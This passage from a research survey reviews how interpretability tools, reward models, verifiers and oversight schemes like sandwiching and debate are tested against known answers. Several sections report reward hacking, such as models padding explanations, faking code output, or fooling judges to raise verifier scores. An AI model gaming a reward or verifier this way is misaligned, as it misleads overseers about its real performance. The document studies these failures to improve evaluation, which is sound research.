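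This result could mean that poor labels hide real differences between methods, but it could also come from the networks themselves. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because the researchers had trained them to pass every swap test. Small gradients would handicap Subnetwork Probing and EAP, which rely on gradients, but not ACDC. Because the networks with better labels were also a different kind of network, the comparison can't show whether the labels or the networks separated the methods.

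### Scoring a circuit when nobody knows the mechanism

In an ordinary language model there is no built-in circuit to compare with, so researchers score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness. They keep the signals inside the circuit, replace everything outside it, and check how well the output survives. The replacement can be a signal from a different prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zero. In the version that Geng and colleagues used, the faithfulness of a circuit S is

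F(S) = −E[ D(p_M ‖ p_S) ]

where p_M gives the full model's probabilities for each possible answer, p_S gives the circuit's, and E is the average over prompts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p_M(y) log(p_M(y)/p_S(y)) over the answers y. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, so the best possible faithfulness is zero.

Geng and colleagues tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits. They used ten tasks from InterpBench and four for which earlier researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models. Those four are indirect object identification, where the model must name who receives something in a sentence about two people; Greater-Than, where it must complete a date range with a later year; Docstring, where it must complete Python documentation; and forming acronyms.

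They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, using signals from other prompts as replacements. On Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. They called a pair misranked when the circuit rated more faithful did worse on this behavioural test. The two circuits in a pair were always the same size, because a larger circuit could do better simply by keeping more of the model.

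They began without a search method, editing each reference circuit by removing some of its components and adding the same number from elsewhere in the network. With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the pretrained models, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on InterpBench. On Greater-Than, replacing the signals with zeros instead of resampling them raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, even though the circuits and their behavioural scores were the same.

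They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task, which produced 1,680 circuits, and compared circuits found by the same method. Edge-SP is Subnetwork Probing applied to connections. The table shows the results with resampling. It gives the average behavioural loss among misranked pairs in percentage points.

| Method | Misranked, pretrained models | Average loss | Misranked, InterpBench | Average loss |
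|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

The losses are small. Each circuit answered 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, an average loss of one or two points means three to six answers out of 300. Some of these reversals may be sampling noise. Larger errors also occur. Among the edited circuits on pretrained models, the gap was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling and in 10,607 of the 16,234 pairs misranked with zeros.

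Some misranking also arises because the two tests measure different things. Suppose the full model gives one name a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.45 and 0.55 has a divergence of only about 0.02 but picks the wrong name. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 picks the right name but has a divergence of about 0.69. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second scores better on the behavioural test, though both tests accurately measure what they are defined to measure.

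Geng and colleagues propose a further cause, which they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what they compute. A circuit may then be rated more faithful because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that had a behavioural gap of at least half a point and that faithfulness had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair, and checked any success on the second set of prompts. In 96 pairs, the better circuit was now rated more faithful. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

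Since the circuits and the scoring formula stayed the same, this is good evidence that the replacement signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. The pairs were selected, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all misrankings context distortion causes. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a search through 50 combinations would overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

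### Published circuits as reference labels

The reference circuits differed in quality. InterpBench's built-in circuits reproduced between 97% and 100% of the full network's answers on held-out inputs. Among the circuits that people had found in pretrained models, the indirect object identification circuit reproduced 99% of the model's answers, the acronym circuit about 88%, and the Docstring circuit only 34%. Another of these, the Greater-Than circuit, gave a valid year almost every time.

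A new method's overlap with the published Docstring circuit is a poor proxy for how well it captures what the model does. The original analysis was not necessarily careless. Automated methods restricted to the same 24 connections averaged between 28% and 37%, so a circuit of that size may be too small to do the task once the signals outside it are replaced. Both the behavioural test and the faithfulness measure use replacement signals, which may distort their results.

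Agreement with the model's answers also doesn't identify the right mechanism. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by EAP-IG matched the network's answers more often on average than the built-in circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. The built-in circuit is the correct one, so a researcher choosing between them by behaviour would usually have picked the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a failure to rank behaviour. The comparison was possible only because InterpBench supplied the true circuit. On a pretrained model, a researcher would have no way to tell whether a circuit with an excellent score was the mechanism.

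### Sparse autoencoders and their proxies

Circuits describe how components work together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address an earlier problem, which is to find the concepts a network represents. Many researchers think that a network stores each concept, or feature, as a direction in its internal activity, and that it fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each activity pattern x as

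x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

with most of the weights z equal to zero. A standard way to train one is to minimise the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which encourages the SAE to use few directions at a time. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by proxies. The oldest are the two quantities SAEs are trained on, which are how accurately the SAE reconstructs the model's activity and how few directions it needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in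 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while the others found almost none despite capturing about 67% of the variation. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well with the wrong directions, and researchers could not detect this from the reconstruction score alone.

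*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with more realistic data. It used 16,384 features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. In a hierarchy, a feature for "golden retriever" would be active only when the one for "dog" was. The SAEs that reconstructed the activity best were poor at finding the features, and the type that found them best was poor at reconstruction. Other researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, which gives some reason to trust the artificial data.

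The best SAE achieved an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when its features were active. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of active cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974. The SAEs still made errors when scored against exact answers, so their failures on language models are probably not all due to bad scoring. But only the classifiers learned from the true labels, so part of the gap between the two scores reflects the value of ground truth for training.

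Other proxies test whether an SAE's features are useful or understandable. In sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier on a few features to recognise something such as the language of a text. In causal editing, they alter features to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city belongs to, and check that other facts stay the same. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active.

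High scores on these tests mean little if an SAE that has learned nothing also gets them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which part of the SAE was fixed at random values or had to stay close to them. On a real language model, the baselines scored about as well as trained SAEs at automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

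The closest matches came largely from a version that was far from random. Its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within that limit can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Two random directions in that model's activity typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit left plenty of room to learn. When the directions could not move at all, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Sparse probing scores stayed close to the trained SAE's even then, which makes the probing result more worrying.

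A stricter control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a good measure should give its features a low score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated metrics fail this test. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude from results like this that a description that predicts when a feature is active establishes a correlation, but doesn't show that the network uses the feature or that the description names the right concept.

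Board games fall between artificial data and language. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) evaluates SAEs on networks that model chess and Othello. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can compare features with exact facts about the board. Those facts are still a proxy for the network's own features, because the network may represent the game using other concepts. An SAE that found those concepts could score lower as a result.

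Researchers can also test the proxies on artificial data. Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, this way in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench features and compared how each test ranked them with how well their directions matched the true ones. The sparse probing rankings agreed reasonably well with the true matches, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9.

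Two other tests did not reliably give better SAEs higher scores. In the first, researchers train a classifier with a deliberate bias, such as treating all doctors as men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the SAE features linked to it. Chanin included an SAE built from the true features, which makes no mistakes, but at the usual setting the test ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When researchers switched off 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score lower. The second test measures whether switching off the features for one category damages only the classifier for that category. At the usual setting, the correlation between its scores and the SAEs' true quality was about zero. On a real language model, with 500 features switched off, both tests also gave SAEs lower scores as the SAEs' training progressed.

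Chanin's result for sparse probing is compatible with that of Korznikov and colleagues, because a test can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a high score to one with random parts. In the easiest version of sparse probing on the artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their directions were far from a perfect match for the true ones. The version Chanin found most reliable, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, also separates SAEs with similar designs poorly. On several of the other measures, retraining with a new random seed changed which of four similar designs came first.

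Chanin could not check automated interpretation or causal editing in this way, because automated interpretation needs text, causal editing needs a language model, and the artificial data has neither. The proxies closest to what people want from interpretability have therefore been tested least against exact answers.

### Small, clean and made of familiar concepts

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues expect a method that fails on InterpBench to fail on the most advanced language models. This inference requires the built networks to be at least as easy to interpret as real ones. InterpBench's networks seem to meet this requirement because they are tiny and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. But their gradients are small, so a method that depends on gradients may do better on a network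 not trained to pass swap tests.

Success on InterpBench doesn't necessarily carry over to pretrained models. With resampling and all four search methods combined, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained models. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of realism, but a researcher who had tested faithfulness only on InterpBench would have underestimated how often it misranks pairs on the pretrained models. InterpBench's networks also have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs, so SAE tests need separate artificial data.

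Making the networks more realistic tends to make their workings less certain. Researchers can't be sure that a network left to learn freely has learned the intended algorithm, as the compressed sorting network showed, and forcing the algorithm on it may leave traces that natural training would not. For their artificial features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many there should be, how often they should occur together and how much their directions should overlap, because nobody knows the right values for a language model. They also assumed that every feature is a straight direction, which may be false for some concepts, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" they had not thought to include.

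A larger artificial network would not solve the problem raised in the reply to Rumbelow, because its builders can only include concepts they already have. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A language model may likewise rely on distinctions that people have no word or test for. A method could recover every feature in SynthSAEBench and still miss these distinctions, which matters for anyone hoping to use such tools to audit a model or detect deception.

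## Reward models tested where the true reward can be computed

A reward model learns to predict which of two responses annotators prefer. It gives each response y a score r(y), and the usual assumption about two responses y and y′, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then train another model to produce high-scoring responses. The choices can come from people, a language model or the judge of a debate between models.

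Developers never observe the true reward, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The comparisons developers hold back for testing come from the same annotators as the training comparisons and include few of the high-scoring responses that the model produces once it is trained against the reward model. When the score rises, developers can't tell from the score alone whether the responses are improving or the model is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

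### A gold reward model in place of human judgement

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. Because the gold model can score any response, they could measure the true reward throughout this optimisation.

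They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original one. For best-of-N sampling it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed two curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much optimisation raises the true reward at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain later. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at about 1,400 candidates, and sampling more makes the selected response worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results for up to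 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses leaving the range that the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the true reward fall.

The curves also separate the effect of optimisation pressure from that of label quality, because the labels and the proxy stay the same along each curve while the outcome changes from a gain to a loss. β shrank as reward models grew, so better proxies delay the loss. More data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

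Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can at best identify the best of those, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with their number. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. Allowing more optimisation without more data then doesn't increase the achievable gain and risks exploiting the proxy.

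A gold model's score can be computed exactly, but it doesn't capture any difference between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In their setup, a response that exploited an error in the gold model would count as a real success. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have shared errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they would against human judgement. The language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

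Later work used even less direct stand-ins for the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the curve fitted to reinforcement learning and fits it to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its "gold reward" is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses.

### Training with verifiable rewards

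For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes several responses to the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and training makes a response more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

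If every response gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

These verifiers also make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) finds them without a judge by rewriting correct answers in provably equivalent forms, so any rejection is an error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one audit it describes, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. Mathematics verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs.

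### An exact score for explanations

Checking an answer is easier than checking the reasons given for it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task from access policies written as code, where both can be checked exactly. Each policy uses a short list of rules to decide whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features of the request, such as the user's authorisation level and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work through them all.

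The model has to explain each decision by citing features. A program finds every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features and from which none can be removed. An explanation loses precision if it cites features outside these reasons, and loses recall if it does not completely cover any of them. The exact score is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

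Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every response. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Two results for the same setting in the table come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | How it differs from the exact verifier | True score after training |
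|---|---|---|
| Exact | No difference | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Similar features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | Randomly misreads which features were cited | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | As above | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | As above | 0.641 |
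| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency verifier was among the most damaging. In the first run, the score it gave ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A developer who saw only the verifier's score would have thought training was going very well. The model had learned to pad its explanations, because citing nearly every feature almost guarantees that the cited features are sufficient. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision.

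The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Almost every response already gave the right decision, so all the responses in a group received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The stale-policy verifier had the wrong rules and often gave the wrong score, but it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, which was enough for the model to learn from because training compares responses within a group.

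Only the verifier differed between these settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of label quality. The direction of the sufficiency result is better established than its size. In the original runs, the sufficiency-trained model ended 0.218 below the exact-trained model on average. In ten runs with different software and settings, it ended lower every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and the gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

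An exact score can also fail to measure what its designers care about. When the models explained decisions from real access policies, the padding model had the highest F1 score, 0.779, despite tying for the lowest precision. Its recall of 0.965 made up for its many irrelevant citations. The differences in F1 were not statistically clear, but anyone choosing by that score would have picked the padding model.

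### Noisy verifiers that were good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and the basic reward is the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a whole group of responses with probability p, then evaluated the model on 90 other problems with the tests left intact.

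Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. It stayed within one percentage point of that at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell much further at higher noise rates. The model's best score was 8 points lower at 40% noise than without noise, and 30 points lower at 50%.

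The formula for the advantage explains most of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group turns its advantages A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. Random label errors shrink the difference between two methods' scores by the same factor. Errors on individual responses can instead change the order within a group, and they did more damage. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups inverted, 0.864 with single responses inverted, and 0.854 with single tests inverted.

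A small check on graduate-level science questions gave a similar result. The model's best score was 0.600 after training without noise and 0.603 after training with 30% noise, but each setting had only one run.

The "clean" verifier in the programming experiment was itself imperfect, because MBPP's three tests per problem accept some wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original tests with training it on about a hundred additional tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points behind when both models were scored on new problems with the additional tests.

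### Which errors a model can exploit

Studies define the noise rate differently. Arunkumar and colleagues misread each of ten features with probability 15%, which corrupted about 80% of the explanations. At a 15% noise rate, Plesner and colleagues left 85% of the groups untouched. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. At 5% noise per feature, Arunkumar and colleagues' model did nearly as well as the exact-trained models.

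The pattern of errors explains more of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model attempted a problem, so it could not learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones on sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. The researchers also tested a systematic error by making the checker accept any response containing a particular word.

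Gupta and Joshi report that a model's accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" caused checker errors, and 0.6% when the word was "python". With "Certainly", the model learned to begin with the word and then do mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up the output. Both words caused the same kind of error, but only the behaviour that went with "Certainly" still solved the problem.

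A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage it caused. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to err consistently in that direction.

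Zhang's result shows that systematic errors can also be harmless. The original MBPP tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, and about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the additional tests were actually wrong, but the share of such programs did not grow during training. The models seem to have been rewarded for mistakes they already made, without learning a general way to cheat. The experiments used small models and at most 800 training steps, so a more capable model might still learn one.

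The direction of a verifier's errors also matters. A verifier that wrongly rejects good answers wastes useful examples, but the model can often work around this. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to solve the sums in Chinese. Wrongly accepting bad answers can reinforce them until they become the model's standard response. In Arunkumar and colleagues' original runs, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the model. The replication gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

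For random errors, the evidence is less consistent on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study in which false acceptances did more harm, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics in which false rejections did. Plesner and colleagues tested unequal error rates, but their experiment can't show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two rates in their design leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a formatting penalty.

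Some developers may be able to train on a verifier's rejections even if its acceptances are unreliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies verifiers whose rejections are usually right but whose acceptances are often wrong, and proposes treating accepted answers as unlabelled. The amount of training signal left depends on how many wrong answers the verifier catches. Public programming tests caught 82% to 91% of them, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%.

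Stronger optimisation makes exploitable errors more harmful, as the gold-model curves showed. Plesner and colleagues found random noise tolerable, but they saw a similar pattern to those curves when they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with real tests.

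Random errors can be harmful even without strong optimisation if training is unstable. With 15% noise per feature, Arunkumar and colleagues' model ended at 0.678 when they limited the size of each update and at 0.083 in an earlier version without that limit. The choice of model can also hide the effect of bad labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

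### Cheap verifiers scored by golden ones

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) moved to medical, legal and financial questions, which have no exact checker. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. They trained Qwen3 models using various inexpensive judges and scored the results with three "golden verifiers": Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

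Training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the verifier gave scores averaging 0.010 below those from the best verifier tested in each setting. It captured 95% of the available improvement, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the golden verifiers. A still cheaper option averaged 0.027 below the best but captured only 46% of the improvement in one medical setting. The researchers selected Gemma after seeing the training results and did not train any model with a golden verifier, so they can't say whether the golden verifiers would have produced better models.

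A judge's agreement with the golden verifiers did not reliably predict training results. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both agreed with the verifiers at an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as judge produced one of the best models, while training Qwen3 8B with itself as judge left it worse than before training. This fits the earlier experiments, because judges with the same overall agreement can differ in whether a model can exploit their errors.

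The golden verifiers are also judges, so their scores contain an unknown amount of error. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's decisions and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is also consistent with an error rate of several percent, and the check did not target responses trained to please a judge. If the judge used in training and the golden judges share a weakness, training can exploit it in both, and the final score will rise. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the separate gold judge as well, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Using three golden verifiers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In another study in the review, nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

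The result for cheap verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than the result for random noise, where the final score came from running the tests. The cheap-verifier result supports using an inexpensive judge to satisfy an expensive one. Whether the answers are equally good for a patient or a client depends on how well the expensive judge recognises good answers after a model has been trained to score well with a similar judge.

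### Checking the verifier before and during training

To detect bad verifiers before training on them, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The rate was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. Combined with whether a verifier scored too high or too low and how often its rewards were all the same, this rate predicted which kind of failure would follow. It did not predict the size of the damage in the replication.

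In a simpler audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted which problems would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Both audits need a better verifier for comparison, and that verifier may be imperfect too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches for wrong answers that a verifier accepts, warns that finding no errors in its strict verifier means only that none appeared among the cases it generated.

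Audits can also become misleading as the trained model improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks in which a response must meet two conditions, such as giving a correct answer and putting it in the required format. One verifier checks only the format. The audit measures how often that verifier scores a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. If q is the share of failures that already have the right format, a perfect format verifier scores

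(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

A perfect format verifier always ranks a success above a failure with the wrong format, but it gives the same score to a success and a failure that has the right format but the wrong answer. As the model masters the format, nearly all the remaining failures are of that second kind. On a set of school mathematics problems, their share of all failures, q, rose from 0.16 to 0.96 during training. The verifier's score fell from 0.922 to 0.519, almost the level of guessing, although the verifier had not changed and had made no mistakes.

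A developer might respond by retraining the verifier on the model's latest responses, which contain few examples of bad formatting. In an experiment on ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that this kind of retraining made a verifier worse at checking its own condition and led to more violations later. Correct labels for that condition did not prevent this when the new data contained almost no violations of it. They recommend testing each verifier on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping examples of them in its training data.

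Verifiers can also get worse at judging stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers can't tell from a falling audit score alone whether the verifier has become less accurate or the mix of failures has changed. To tell the difference, they need exact labels for each condition and enough failures of each kind to test the verifier on.

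## Sandwiching: oversight tested with answers only experts hold

When no program can check a model's answers, researchers can still test an overseer if someone else knows the right answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed doing this with models that know more than some people but less than others. Its example was GPT-3, an early language model trained on a lot of medical text. GPT-3 could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it imitated those strangers. People who know less medicine than the model can't easily train it to stop doing this, or tell whether it is giving the best advice it can.

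### Cotra's design and the first test

Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups in capability. The less capable group has to get the model to produce work as good as the experts would get from it. For example, people who speak English but barely any French might supervise a model that translates between the languages, and fluent speakers of both would set the standard. Cotra wanted tasks with no simple training signal, which ruled out games such as Go. She also wanted methods that work across subjects, so researchers could not rely on their own knowledge of a particular subject.

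Anthropic ran the first test in 2022, in a project led by Samuel Bowman. To simplify the design, the team let participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and used existing answer keys instead of experts.

One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model and a different 100 without it.

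| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat its best solo score by about ten points on both MMLU and QuALITY. These figures exclude one participant per task who, without help, scored far higher than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both outscored the model, so they did not fit the role of overseers less capable than the model. But excluding them made it harder to see cases in which the model's help was useless. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do, although participants' accuracy rose by only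 0.7 points on average from the first half of the work to the second.

The model made people more accurate and more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, a bigger increase than in their accuracy. The combined vote, which gave more weight to confident answers, reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions and was right on 81% of those, so about 16 of its 22 errors were made at 99% confidence. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims from the model because they knew too little to check them. Such errors are hard to manage because an overseer who feels sure has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

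### Debate and consultancy

The model in that test made mistakes but had no incentive to mislead anyone. Debate and consultancy create that incentive by making a model defend an answer that may be wrong. In both, the researchers know the right answer and withhold it from the judge.

In consultancy, researchers assign a single model, the consultant, one of two possible answers, which is wrong half the time. The consultant argues for it over several rounds while the judge asks questions. The judge then chooses an answer, and the researchers compare it with the answer key. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, so a higher score means the judge could tell good arguments from bad ones.

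In debate, two copies of a model each defend one of the two answers. In a common version, both write a speech in each round without seeing the other's speech for that round, and the judge reads the whole exchange before choosing. Researchers may repeat each debate with the speeches in the opposite order, in case the order sways the judge. They hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage.

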